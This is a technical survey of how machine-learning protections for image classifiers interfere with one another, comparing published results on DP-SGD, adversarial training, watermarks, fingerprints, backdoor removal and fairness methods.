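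Duddu and colleagues assume that any defence applied after DP-SGD preserves its privacy guarantee, but this isn't always true. To remove backdoors, they fine-tune the model on a tenth of the training images, which uses private records a second time. Without clipping and noise in that step, the original ε no longer covers the final model.

The success of a membership inference attack can change even when ε does not, for instance if the second defence makes the model memorise more. Sharma and colleagues therefore report both. In their experiments, the attack is much more informative than ε, because they set the target ε to 50. That allows one person's record to make some outcome about 5 × 10²¹ times more likely, so the formal guarantee excludes almost nothing. But a low attack score, like a high robust accuracy, may only mean that the attack was weak.

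The choice of privacy metric can affect whether two defences are found to conflict. Sharma and colleagues found a conflict between DP-SGD and dataset inference where earlier work had found none. They point out that the earlier experiments assessed the differentially private model by classification accuracy, whereas theirs used membership inference, so the two results are hard to compare.

### Comparing whole vectors

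A single score that combines the metrics depends on arbitrary units. Suppose model P has 80% clean accuracy and ε = 3, and model Q has 76% and ε = 1. If the score is accuracy in percent minus ε, P scores higher, with 77 to Q's 75. If accuracy is written as a fraction instead, Q scores higher, with −0.24 to P's −2.20.

Averaging metrics on the same scale can be just as misleading. The face classifier with both adversarial training and pruning has a clean accuracy of 80.28%, a robust accuracy of zero, and stops 100% of the backdoor attacks. Its average is about 60, the same as for a model that scores 60 on all three, which hides the complete failure of one protection. Duddu and colleagues also note that a 5% loss for one defence may matter more than a 10% loss for another, depending on the application.

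Pareto comparison avoids this weighting. After reversing the metrics for which lower is better, vector M dominates vector M′ if

$$M_i \ge M'_i \;\text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad M_j > M'_j \;\text{ for at least one } j$$

An owner can discard every combination that another one dominates. The rest form the Pareto frontier, where improving one metric means worsening another.

On the face data, adversarial training with pruning dominates the undefended model because it has the same clean and robust accuracy and lower attack success. It doesn't dominate adversarial training alone, which has lower clean accuracy but much higher robust accuracy. An owner who worries mostly about doctored photographs should prefer adversarial training alone. A combination of conflicting defences can lie on the Pareto frontier because a Pareto comparison ranks the available models and doesn't measure how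 one defence affected the other.

A small difference on one metric can prevent domination. On Fashion-MNIST, the combination is better than the undefended model on robust accuracy and attack success but 0.58 points worse on clean accuracy, so it doesn't strictly dominate. It does dominate if the owner ignores differences below two points. Adding metrics also makes domination rarer, because a model that is better on even one metric is not dominated.

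*FAIRPLAI* (2025) trains a family of models with different privacy budgets (ε) and fairness limits, then plots each model's accuracy, privacy budget and gap between groups. The people responsible can see which combinations are possible and choose among them.

The plot doesn't show which model to choose, and *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) acknowledges that no universal rule exists. The paper studies sets of models that fit the same data about equally well, where a larger set can improve robustness but leak more about the data. Its proposed rule prioritises privacy by excluding every set size at which an attacker can reconstruct the data too accurately. The rule also involves finding the "knee" of the curve, the point after which further gains in robustness bring disproportionately large losses of privacy.

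The owner of the face classifier could use a similar rule by requiring, say, at least 30% robust accuracy and choosing the most accurate model that meets this minimum. That would rule out adversarial training with pruning.

### How many defences researchers could test

Sharma and colleagues examined 35 published defences and found that 14 (40%) were replicable. Of the rest, 17 had no public code or had bugs that couldn't be fixed, and four worked only with tabular data, while the framework handles images. Only 11 defences ended up in the framework. Some of the others failed because they needed outdated or incompatible software.

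These 11 defences may not be typical. Defences with well-maintained code for images were the most likely to be included, and there is no evidence that they interfere as often as the rest. All 700 or so combinations used the same dataset, CIFAR-10, and the same small network, ResNet-20. The published tables include no combination with a fairness defence, even though one of the metrics, demographic parity, measures fairness.

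Duddu and colleagues studied eleven defences, which make 55 pairs, but ran their own experiments on only 30. They excluded seven pairs in which both defences had the same purpose, eight that earlier work had already tested, and the ten in which both defences act during training. Only four of the eleven defences applied to a table of census data, and the researchers could test just two pairs on it.

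Better software could at least fill the gaps in the metric vectors. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, present a Python library that groups its attacks, defences and metrics under eight risks:

- The security risks are adversarial inputs, poisoning and model theft.
- The privacy risks are membership inference, inference of hidden attributes, reconstruction of training data, and inference of overall properties of the dataset, such as the share of women in it.
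- The fairness risk is discriminatory behaviour.

The Amulet paper reviews eleven existing libraries and finds none that covers security, privacy and fairness together. Most attacks in Amulet take a model in a standard format and return a result that the matching metric can score. A researcher could therefore run the adversarial-input attack on a classifier with pruning alone and get the robust accuracy missing from the table above.

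For membership inference, the library reports the usual average scores and the share of training records that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-training records. This share can reveal an attack that recognises a few people with near certainty and guesses about everyone else, which would barely affect the average scores.

Amulet offers no defence against the inference of dataset properties or hidden attributes. Waheed and colleagues designed it to measure how one defence affects other risks, not how two defences affect each other, so researchers studying interference have to build the combinations and choose the baselines separately.

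## Why do other defences weaken watermarks and fingerprints?

A backdoor watermark works because the model has memorised something that ordinary training data would never teach it, such as that one particular traffic sign is a "frog". Other defences aim to prevent or erase this kind of learning. DP-SGD limits how much a model can learn from any single example, and fine-tuning and pruning remove links between triggers and labels, whether an attacker or the model's owner planted them. In the best-documented experiment on adversarial training, the watermark survived, contrary to what researchers had expected, but the model became less resistant to adversarial images.

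That experiment comes from Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*. They combined three ownership methods with adversarial training and with DP-SGD at a privacy budget of ε = 3. They used a four-layer network for Fashion-MNIST and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. Altogether they trained more than 1,000 models, with five runs for each defence alone and ten for each pair. The ownership methods were:

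- **A backdoor watermark** of 100 trigger images with random labels. The triggers came from a different dataset, such as traffic signs for the CIFAR-10 classifier.
- **Radioactive data**, a data watermark. The owner makes invisible changes to 10% of the training images, using a procedure much like the search for adversarial examples. A model trained on these images has a lower loss on the marked version of an image than on the original, and the score is the size of that gap.
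- **Dataset inference**, the fingerprint that compares distances from the decision boundary.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Watermark accuracy** | | | |
| Watermark alone | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| With adversarial training | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| With DP-SGD | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| **Radioactive-data score** | | | |
| Radioactive data alone | 0.284 | 0.191 | 0.202 |
| With adversarial training | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
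| With DP-SGD | 0.091 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| **Robust accuracy** | | | |
| Adversarial training alone | 95% | 69% | 82% |
| With the watermark | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| With radioactive data | 95% | 69% | 81% |

The p-value for dataset inference stayed below 10⁻³⁰ in every combination. Szyller and Asokan counted a pair as a conflict if watermark accuracy fell by more than 30 points, robust or clean accuracy fell by more than 10 points, the radioactive-data score was below 0.01, or the p-value was above 0.001. These limits are much looser than the 5% that Sharma and colleagues treat as severe.

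### DP-SGD and the trigger images

A classifier can learn a trigger's random label only by memorising that one image. This takes a large change to the parameters, so the image has a large gradient during training. DP-SGD shrinks such gradients most because it clips each example's gradient to a threshold C. If a trigger's gradient is ten times longer than C, clipping removes nine-tenths of its length, while an ordinary photograph's gradient that is shorter than C is unchanged. Since the labels are random, learning one trigger also doesn't help the model learn the next.

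Szyller and Asokan conclude that DP-SGD destroys the watermark. On CIFAR-10 this is clearly right, since 12% is about what a model would get by guessing among ten labels. On the other two datasets, it depends on how the owner tests for the mark. A model that has never seen the secret labels matches each one with a probability of 1/10, so the probability that it matches at least k of the 100 is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{100} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.1^{\,i}\, 0.9^{\,100-i}$$

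This is Szyller and Asokan's verification formula, rewritten to count matches instead of errors. It gives about 3 × 10⁻¹² for the 36 matches on MNIST and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the 30 on Fashion-MNIST. An owner who had committed to the triggers in advance could still make a strong case with either model, but not if their test requires 90% watermark accuracy. A weakened watermark also leaves less margin if a thief then fine-tunes the copy.

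The CIFAR-10 result is also weak evidence about useful private models, because DP-SGD alone reduced that classifier's clean accuracy from 92% to 38%. Szyller and Asokan chose the network because it could support all three ownership methods, and acknowledge that other private training methods are more accurate.

### Why radioactive data survives DP-SGD

Szyller and Asokan expected DP-SGD to suppress radioactive data as well, because both kinds of mark teach the model something that isn't in the original dataset. The score fell but stayed well above 0.01. They explain that the marked images align with a few chosen directions, called carriers, so many images shift the model in the same direction.

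The DP-SGD formula shows why the number of marked images could matter. Suppose each training step draws 500 images from a set of 50,000. On average, those 500 include one of the 100 triggers, or 50 of the 5,000 radioactive images. After clipping, a single trigger can contribute at most C to the summed gradient, but 50 images whose gradients point in exactly the same direction can contribute up to 50C. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σC in both cases. The gradients of real images would agree only partly, but the part they share would still add up.

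Radioactive data marks at least fifty times as many images as the watermark has triggers, so the number of images may explain its survival as much as their alignment does. The white-square watermark used by Duddu and colleagues would be a fairer comparison because it puts the same trigger on 10% of the images. But they did not test it with DP-SGD and relied on Szyller and Asokan's conclusion about that combination.

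The near-perfect survival on CIFAR-10, where the gap fell only from 0.202 to 0.19, also needs caution because the model with both defences had a clean accuracy of only 35%. Poor models tend to have larger losses, so a gap of 0.19 may be weaker evidence for this model than for one that classifies well.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training discourages a model from fitting unusual examples closely, so Szyller and Asokan expected it to interfere with learning the triggers. It didn't, probably because they applied it to the triggers as well as the rest of the training data. The network was therefore trained to give each trigger its secret label even when the image was slightly altered. Unlike DP-SGD, adversarial training doesn't limit how much the model can learn from one image.

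Robust accuracy fell instead, by 18 points on Fashion-MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10. This surprised Szyller and Asokan, since the triggers look nothing like the ordinary images. They suspect that the network still represents the two kinds of image in similar ways. A randomly labelled trigger would then create a small region of wrong answers close to ordinary images, where an attack can easily find it. They doubt that a larger network would help, because theirs already fitted the training data well.

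This result shows that the two defences conflict because watermarking weakens adversarial training. Duddu and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both cite it as evidence of the reverse, that adversarial training suppresses watermarks. A model owner who followed their account would check the watermark, find it intact and miss the loss of robustness. Sharma and colleagues also found a conflict in their own experiment with a white-square watermark, but they report only that the conflict exists, so it is unclear which defence got worse.

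The size of the loss is uncertain. A robust accuracy of 82% on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly high, given that Mądry and colleagues' network reached 46% against their strongest attacks. The permitted changes or the strength of the attack may have differed, so the fall in robust accuracy is more informative than the accuracy before or after it. Szyller and Asokan also give two values, 88% and 82%, for the clean accuracy of adversarial training alone on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy with the watermark was 78%, so the loss was either ten points or four.

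The paper's claim that clean accuracy held up is shaky. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, its statistical test could not confirm that accuracy had stayed within the ten-point limit. The test succeeded after the researchers widened the limit to eleven points, but this is weak evidence because they chose the new limit after seeing the results.

Radioactive data fared much worse than the watermark. Its score dropped almost to zero, while robust accuracy hardly changed. The mark consists of small changes that resemble adversarial perturbations, so adversarial training teaches the model to ignore the kind of difference the ownership test measures.

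The owner of the model may not know such a mark exists. Szyller and Asokan describe a company that buys radioactive data from one supplier and has another train the model and add a watermark. If the company also wants adversarial training, that training destroys the evidence that the first supplier's data was used, and the watermark makes the training less effective. They recommend that suppliers declare in advance which training methods are incompatible with their marks.

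### Fine-tuning and pruning

Fine-tuning on clean images weakens a watermark. The secret labels no longer contribute to the loss, so the updates can overwrite the parameters that stored them. Pruning weakens a watermark more directly because it targets unusual activations, which the owner's trigger causes just as an attacker's does.

Duddu and colleagues tested both methods on their white-square watermark:

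| | Watermark alone | After fine-tuning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fashion-MNIST** | | | |
| Watermark accuracy (%) | 99.91 | 10.18 | 71.31 |
| Attack success (%) | – | 10.18 | 71.32 |
| **Faces (UTKFace)** | | | |
| Watermark accuracy (%) | 100.00 | 46.92 | 0.00 |
| Attack success (%) | – | 46.92 | 0.00 |

When the same white square serves as both the watermark and the backdoor, watermark accuracy and attack success are practically identical because they measure the same thing. Any success for one defence is therefore a failure for the other.

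Duddu and colleagues tried two trigger sizes, three shares of marked images and, for pruning, a range of thresholds. None of these settings worked, and none could have, because a conflict was unavoidable in this set-up. A more informative experiment would give the owner and the attacker different triggers and test whether any method can remove one without removing the other. Ordinary fine-tuning has no obvious way to do this, since it uses no information about either trigger.

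Sometimes the watermark survives and the other defence fails. When the owner embedded the watermark by changing the training loss, pruning on Fashion-MNIST reduced watermark accuracy from 85.61% to 58.65%. On the face dataset, watermark accuracy was 99.73% after pruning, but attack success was 99.60%, so pruning had not removed the backdoor. Duddu and colleagues tried 36 combinations of watermark settings on each dataset, but these didn't resolve the conflict.

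A data watermark can do slightly better because its owner doesn't need the trigger to work every time. The test compares the model's output probabilities for 100 marked and 100 unmarked images, and a small but consistent difference can be enough. After fine-tuning on Fashion-MNIST, detection fell from 100% to zero. With a smaller trigger on 30% of the images, detection after pruning was 100%, even though attack success had fallen to 59.90%. Duddu and colleagues count this as no conflict on Fashion-MNIST, since pruning alone left attack success at 66.44%. But pruning had hardly removed the backdoor, which still worked more than half the time, and the conflict remained on the face images.

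Sharma and colleagues also found a conflict between a white-square watermark and pruning. They used another pruning method and the CIFAR-10 dataset, so the finding doesn't depend on one piece of code. They don't report watermark accuracy for the two defences combined either.

### Ways to keep the mark

Szyller and Asokan first tried weaker settings for each defence, but these either helped too little or weakened protection too much. They then applied adversarial training or DP-SGD only to the ordinary images and trained the marks separately with a normal optimiser.

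This worked well for the watermark with DP-SGD, raising watermark accuracy from 36% to 97% on MNIST, from 30% to 99% on Fashion-MNIST and from 12% to 67% on CIFAR-10 without lowering clean accuracy. It did little for adversarial training, where robust accuracy with the watermark stayed at 51% on Fashion-MNIST and rose only from 65% to 69% on CIFAR-10. Watermark accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 90%. The radioactive-data score stayed below 0.01 on all three datasets.

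Szyller and Asokan ask whether a model trained this way is still differentially private, since some parameter updates use neither clipping nor noise. There is a good argument that it is, at least for the private images. If the triggers are public and don't depend on the private data, a training step that uses only triggers is post-processing of the current model, which preserves differential privacy. The triggers get no privacy protection, but they don't need it because they are traffic signs.

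Changing the private training method may not help. ScatterDP computes fixed features from each image and trains a small private classifier on them. Szyller and Asokan did not test ScatterDP with a watermark, but they judge that its classifier is too small to store one and that a larger classifier would lose the method's advantage.

Thakkar and colleagues proposed a repair for adversarial training in 2023, which Duddu and colleagues summarise. The triggers are adversarial examples, but with larger changes than the model meets in training. If r is the largest change that adversarial training covers, the two goals are

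$$f(x+\delta) = y \;\text{ for all } \lVert\delta\rVert \le r, \qquad f(x+\delta_w) = y_w \;\text{ with } \lVert\delta_w\rVert > r$$

where y is the correct label and y_w the owner's secret one. The model has to resist every change up to r, and the watermark sits just outside that region, so the two requirements no longer contradict each other.

Duddu and colleagues report that this can make the pair compatible, but they give no figures for its drawbacks, some of which follow from the design. Larger changes are easier to see, so a thief who monitors queries could recognise the triggers and refuse to answer them. A thief could also retrain the copy adversarially with a larger r, which would bring the triggers back into the region where the model learns the correct label. The repair also addresses watermarks that adversarial training would erase. In Szyller and Asokan's experiment, the watermark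 survived without the repair but the model lost robust accuracy, and it's unclear whether larger changes would restore that accuracy.

The owner can also keep the mark out of the model, as the watermark that falsifies 0.2% of the answers does. On Fashion-MNIST, Duddu and colleagues measured a watermark accuracy of 100% in a thief's copy whether they had protected the original with adversarial training, DP-SGD, fine-tuning or pruning. On the faces, the accuracy was 78.10% without another defence, 80.95% with adversarial training, 69.52% with fine-tuning and 73.33% with pruning. The two drops are small enough to be chance over five runs.

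However, this watermark doesn't protect against theft of the model file, because the model itself carries no mark. Someone who trains a copy on the model's answers could also use DP-SGD, which would probably make the mark much weaker, because the false answers are rare and contradict the rest of the data, much like the triggers that DP-SGD suppressed in the earlier experiment.

### The dispute over fingerprints

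Fingerprints should be easier than watermarks to combine with other defences, since they plant nothing that another defence could remove. But they rely on traits that training produces, and adversarial training and DP-SGD both change training. Published experiments have given conflicting results on whether this affects dataset inference.

| | Szyller and Asokan | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
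| Adversarial training method | PGD | TRADES |
| DP-SGD settings | ε = 3, C = 1 | ε = 50, C = 2 |
| Datasets | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
| Network for CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-20 |
| Published fingerprint result | p-value below 10⁻³⁰ | Verdict only |
| With adversarial training | Compatible | Conflict |
| With DP-SGD | Compatible | Conflict |

TRADES is a version of adversarial training that keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty when small changes to an image alter the prediction. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the difference in methods may explain the disagreement about adversarial training. This is plausible because each method shapes the decision boundary differently, and dataset inference measures distances to that boundary.

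Sharma and colleagues' other explanations are weaker. Dataset inference only queries the finished model, so it can't change robust accuracy, which they object that Szyller and Asokan don't report for the pair. For the same reason, the two studies' different privacy metrics can't explain the disagreement about DP-SGD. Sharma and colleagues also find it unclear which network the earlier study used on which dataset, but Szyller and Asokan list ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, the same network Sharma and colleagues used for it.

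The new conflicts could only have come from a drop in the fingerprint's confidence score or in clean accuracy. Adversarial training and DP-SGD usually lower clean accuracy on their own, and under Sharma and colleagues' rule that can be enough for a conflict. Lower accuracy is unlikely to explain the conflict with DP-SGD, because they found no conflict between DP-SGD and explanations, where the loss of accuracy should be the same. It could still explain the conflict with adversarial training. In their comparison with earlier work, all five pairs that include adversarial training were conflicts, although they attribute the one with explanations mainly to the explanation metric.

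The DP-SGD result is harder to understand because the conflict appeared at a privacy budget of 50 but not at 3. With the same training schedule, a budget of 50 needs much less noise than a budget of 3, so it should disturb the fingerprint less.

In principle, dataset inference can work on a differentially private model, because the fingerprint pools evidence from many records and DP-SGD limits the influence of each one. For a group of k records, the factor e^ε in the privacy guarantee grows to about e^{kε}. With ε = 3 and ten records, the factor is e³⁰, or roughly 10¹³, which is too large for the guarantee to rule out much.

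The finding that the pairs are compatible is also open to doubt. Szyller and Asokan noticed that dataset inference could flag models as stolen when their makers had trained them independently, on different images from the same distribution. A tiny p-value may therefore show only that two models learned from similar data. If so, it would stay tiny under adversarial training or DP-SGD even if the defence had removed the evidence of theft. The test doesn't flag every model as stolen, since it failed on the face classifier with fairness regularisation. To settle the question, researchers would have to publish p-values for both stolen and independent models, with and without each defence.

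In 2021, Lukas and colleagues reported a conflict for another kind of fingerprint, which consists of adversarial examples that fool the owner's model and its copies but not independent models. According to Duddu and colleagues, this fingerprint stops working if either the owner's model or the copy undergoes adversarial training. This makes sense, because adversarial training corrects the mistakes that the fingerprint relies on. Sharma and colleagues cite the result in support of their own, but it is weak evidence about dataset inference, which doesn't need those mistakes.

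Sharma and colleagues tested dataset inference with a different defence, which cleans incoming images with an autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input) and leaves the classifier unchanged. Neither robust accuracy nor the fingerprint's score changed noticeably. This fits the idea that adversarial training disturbs the fingerprint by moving the classifier's decision boundary.

Both groups that tested dataset inference with backdoor removal found the two defences compatible. Duddu and colleagues obtained p-values below 0.05 after both fine-tuning and pruning, and Sharma and colleagues found no conflict with their own pruning method. Maini and colleagues designed dataset inference to recognise copies that a thief has fine-tuned, so it should also tolerate fine-tuning by the owner.

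## Why do robustness, privacy and fairness training work against each other?

Adversarial training, DP-SGD and fairness methods all affect how strongly each training example moves the model's parameters. Adversarial training replaces each example with a harder one, which usually makes its gradient longer. Fairness methods often give more influence to a group on which the model performs badly, and that group's gradients tend to be long already. DP-SGD works against both by shortening long gradients.

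*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) considers every pair among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty estimation, and gives examples of how improving either one can harm the other. The paper deliberately collects harmful cases, so it doesn't show how common they are. Most of the evidence on the three pairs below comes from particular training methods on small image classifiers, and some conflicts shrank when researchers changed the method. Proofs that two defences can't both succeed are much rarer and hold only under strict conditions.

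### Adversarial training and membership inference

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tests whether adversarial training makes it easier to find out whose data a model was trained on. The simplest attack in the paper classifies an image as training data if the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. A second version checks the confidence after altering the image with PGD. Half of the images tested were training images, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

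| | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy, undefended model | 55.85% | 57.12% | 57.43% |
| Attack accuracy, adversarial training | 68.83% | 64.49% | 75.67% |
| Robust accuracy on training images | 99.00% | 96.91% | 96.08% |
| Robust accuracy on test images | 77.63% | 68.06% | 46.61% |

The last two rows suggest why. Adversarial training teaches the model to give the right answer everywhere in a small region around each training image, but this works much less well for new images. The model therefore still gives a confident correct answer for an altered training image but often doesn't for an altered new one, and an attacker can use this difference to infer which images were in the training set.

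Song and colleagues conclude that all six defences they tested increase the risk, but their results include an exception. On Fashion-MNIST, attack accuracy was between 50% and 53% for three training methods with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, below the 57.12% for the undefended model. These models barely overfitted. One had a clean accuracy of 75.13% on its training images and 74.29% on new ones. When they used the same method on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, few enough for the model to fit closely, attack accuracy rose from 71.50% to as much as 78.50%.

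The leak therefore seems to come from overfitting, which robust training often makes worse. Song and colleagues also added a penalty to adversarial training that keeps the model's outputs for ordinary and altered images similar. On Fashion-MNIST, attack accuracy fell from 64.49% to 51.49% and robust accuracy rose from 68.06% to 78.65%, while clean accuracy fell by about four points. On the faces, the attack still succeeded 63.14% of the time. Song and colleagues leave open whether the conflict is fundamental, but the Fashion-MNIST result is good evidence that it isn't, at least for these attacks.

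### What DP-SGD does to adversarial examples

An owner who wants a formal privacy guarantee as well has to combine adversarial training with DP-SGD. Logistic regression, a very simple classifier, shows what happens to the gradients. If the model gives an example's correct label the probability p, the gradient for that example has length

$$\lVert g\rVert = (1-p)\,\lVert x\rVert$$

Suppose ‖x‖ is 1 and the clipping threshold C is 0.1. An image with p = 0.9 has a gradient of length 0.1, which DP-SGD does not clip. If an attack lowers p to 0.4, the gradient grows to 0.6 and clipping removes five-sixths of it. The altered image moves the model no further than the original would have, although the model could have learned much more from it.

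Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, studied logistic regression on data that a flat boundary can separate with a margin of γ. They derived an upper bound on the loss after t training steps. Adversarial training with changes of size c reduces the margin in the bound from γ to γ − c. Privacy adds terms proportional to dσ², where d is the number of input dimensions and σ the noise level. The interaction contrast of their four bounds is

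$$I = -\frac{d\sigma^2}{t}\left(\frac{(1+c)^2-1}{8}+\frac{c}{\gamma}\right)$$

A negative contrast is beneficial because a lower loss is better, but this one shrinks towards zero as training continues. In this model, the two increases in loss are roughly additive. But these are only bounds, and Hayes and colleagues don't claim they are tight. The analysis also leaves out clipping, because it scales the inputs so that no gradient has a norm greater than one.

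Their neural network for MNIST did show some compounding. Its clean accuracy was 99.03% without defences, 99.20% with adversarial training, 96.10% with privacy training at ε = 3.8, and 94.43% with both. If the two effects simply added, accuracy with both would have been 96.27%, which is 1.84 points higher than the actual result. They don't report how much accuracy varied between runs, so part of this gap may be chance.

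### Training with both defences at once

Duddu and colleagues did not test adversarial training with DP-SGD, but Bu, Li and Zhao had proposed DP-Adv, a simple way to combine them, in 2021. DP-Adv replaces every image in a batch with one adversarial version, then clips the gradients and adds noise as in ordinary DP-SGD. Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis tested it in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) on a four-layer network, with ε = 1 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and ε = 3 for CIFAR-10.

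| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean accuracy (%)** | | | |
| DP-SGD alone | 94.67 | 81.85 | 54.62 |
| Adversarial training alone | 99.11 | 85.72 | 65.97 |
| Both | 94.70 | 72.50 | 43.08 |
| **Robust accuracy (%)** | | | |
| Adversarial training alone | 94.59 | 76.71 | 33.69 |
| Both | 73.15 | 46.99 | 24.37 |

Adding privacy reduced robust accuracy on all three datasets, including by 30 points on Fashion-MNIST. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise limit what the model can learn. On CIFAR-10, lower clean accuracy can explain the whole loss, since the ratio of robust to clean accuracy rose from 51% to 57%. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 89% to 65%, so the model also became easier to fool on images it would otherwise classify correctly.

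DP-Adv protected privacy well by comparison. On CIFAR-10, the membership inference attack did little better than guessing, even when each class was tested separately. DP-SGD therefore seems to prevent the extra leakage that adversarial training causes, at least under this simple attack.

Thakkar and colleagues doubt that the formal privacy guarantee still holds, because DP-Adv creates the adversarial images without any privacy protection. Their doubt seems unfounded as long as the attack on each image uses only that image and the current model. Removing one person's image then still removes only one clipped gradient from any training step that used it, which the privacy accountant already covers.

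### Can a private model be robust?

Earlier experiments suggested that DP-SGD on its own makes models easier to fool. Bu and Zhang (2022) dispute this in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*. They trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on public images, and chose the learning rate and clipping threshold for robustness. Their CIFAR-10 results include all four models needed for an interaction contrast. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

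| | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.29 | 53.56 |
| DP-SGD (ε = 2) | 89.69 | 68.85 |
| Adversarial training | 93.42 | 83.07 |
| Both | 90.46 | 75.56 |

DP-SGD raised robust accuracy from 53.56% to 68.85% in the undefended model, a gain of 15.29 points, but lowered it from 83.07% to 75.56% in the adversarially trained one, a loss of 7.51 points. The interaction contrast is the second change minus the first, −7.51 − 15.29 = −22.80 points, which is a large harmful interaction. Most of it comes from the 15.29-point gain not carrying over to the adversarially trained model. An owner who already uses adversarial training loses only the 7.51 points by adding DP-SGD.

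These results depend heavily on the training settings. With settings chosen for clean accuracy, a private model with the same ε had a robust accuracy of 0.16%. Bu and Zhang suggest that poor settings may explain the earlier findings. But they also trained a whole network on CelebA, a celebrity-face dataset, without searching carefully for robust settings. Its robust accuracy was about 1%, with or without privacy, even against an attacker limited to changes of 2 per pixel. DP-SGD therefore can't generally replace adversarial training.

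### Averaging before clipping

Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, combine DP-SGD with randomised smoothing, a defence that can certify a prediction without relying on any particular attack. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change to the image shorter than r can alter the result:

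$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

σ is the level of noise in the images, which is separate from the noise in DP-SGD, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, r is about 0.32. The method estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with r at or above a chosen value.

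This works only if the model can classify noisy images, so it should also train on them. But if each noisy copy of a photograph contributed its own clipped gradient, one person's influence would grow with the number of copies. Wu and colleagues avoid this by averaging the gradients of the original and its K copies before clipping:

$$\bar g_i = \mathrm{clip}_C\left(\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{j=0}^{K}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,x_i^j,y_i)\right)$$

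One photograph adds at most C to the sum, however many copies of it there are, so ε stays the same. Wu and colleagues point out that this is also true when the copies are adversarial.

At ε = 3 and r = 0.25, the best version raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3% with ordinary DP-SGD to 44.3%, while clean accuracy fell only from 89.74% to 87.89%. On Fashion-MNIST, certified accuracy rose from 53.2% to 75.9%, while clean accuracy fell by about two points. The best CIFAR-10 version used adversarial copies, but plain noisy copies reached 41.8% with much less computation.

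Robust training can therefore work very well inside DP-SGD. It is less clear how much DP-SGD still lowers accuracy, because Wu and colleagues don't include a non-private model trained on noisy copies. The high clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also depends heavily on a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection. Thakkar and colleagues, who used a much smaller network, reached 43.08% with both defences.

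Learning a classifier that is both robust and private can take more training examples than learning one with either property alone. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Ghazi and colleagues that proves this for classifiers that split the data with a flat boundary. The two properties are not generally incompatible, so an owner with enough data could still have both.

### Why DP-SGD harms small groups

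In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that DP-SGD reduces accuracy most for groups with little or complex data. In one experiment on classifying handwritten digits, they made the digit 8 the minority class by cutting its training images from 5,851 to 500. The model trained without DP-SGD recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s, while the model trained with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

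Clipping alone reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss appeared when the researchers also added noise. The noise had a large effect on the 8s because they were rare, as watermark triggers are. Each batch of 256 images contained about 2.3 images of an 8, compared with about 27 of each digit that kept all its images. Clipping limited each image's gradient to a length of 1, so the 8s could add at most about 2.3 to the summed gradient in any direction, while each of the other digits could add up to about 27. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.8.

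Clipping also affected the 8s more than the other digits. When the researchers trained without clipping or noise, the average gradient of the 8s started at a length of 12, and those of the larger classes started at less than 3. The longer gradient let the model learn the rare digit quickly, and within ten epochs (passes through the data) all these averages were shorter than 1. With clipping, the average gradient of the 8s was still close to 20 after 50 epochs.

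When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. Group size isn't the only factor, since a model trained with DP-SGD on nature photographs still recognised reptiles well despite having few examples of them.

*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a measure from Esipova and colleagues, which isolates the part of the unfairness that comes from privacy. For group k, the cost of privacy is

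$$\pi_k = \mathrm{acc}_k(\text{non-private model}) - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{acc}_k(\text{private model})\right]$$

For the digits, accuracy falls by 20 points for the 8s and 1 point for the 2s, a gap of 19. A gap of zero wouldn't make a model fair. If a classifier is already 20 points less accurate for one group and privacy lowers accuracy by five points for both groups, the gap is zero but the original 20-point difference remains.

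### Repairing the gradients

A common fairness method gives a small group's examples more weight, but DP-SGD largely cancels this. If the developer multiplies a gradient by ten before clipping, clipping cuts it back to the limit C. Multiplying it after clipping preserves the extra weight but lets one record contribute up to 10C, which requires ten times as much noise for the same privacy guarantee. Repeating a person's photograph in the training set also requires more noise, because that person's copies can together contribute more than C.

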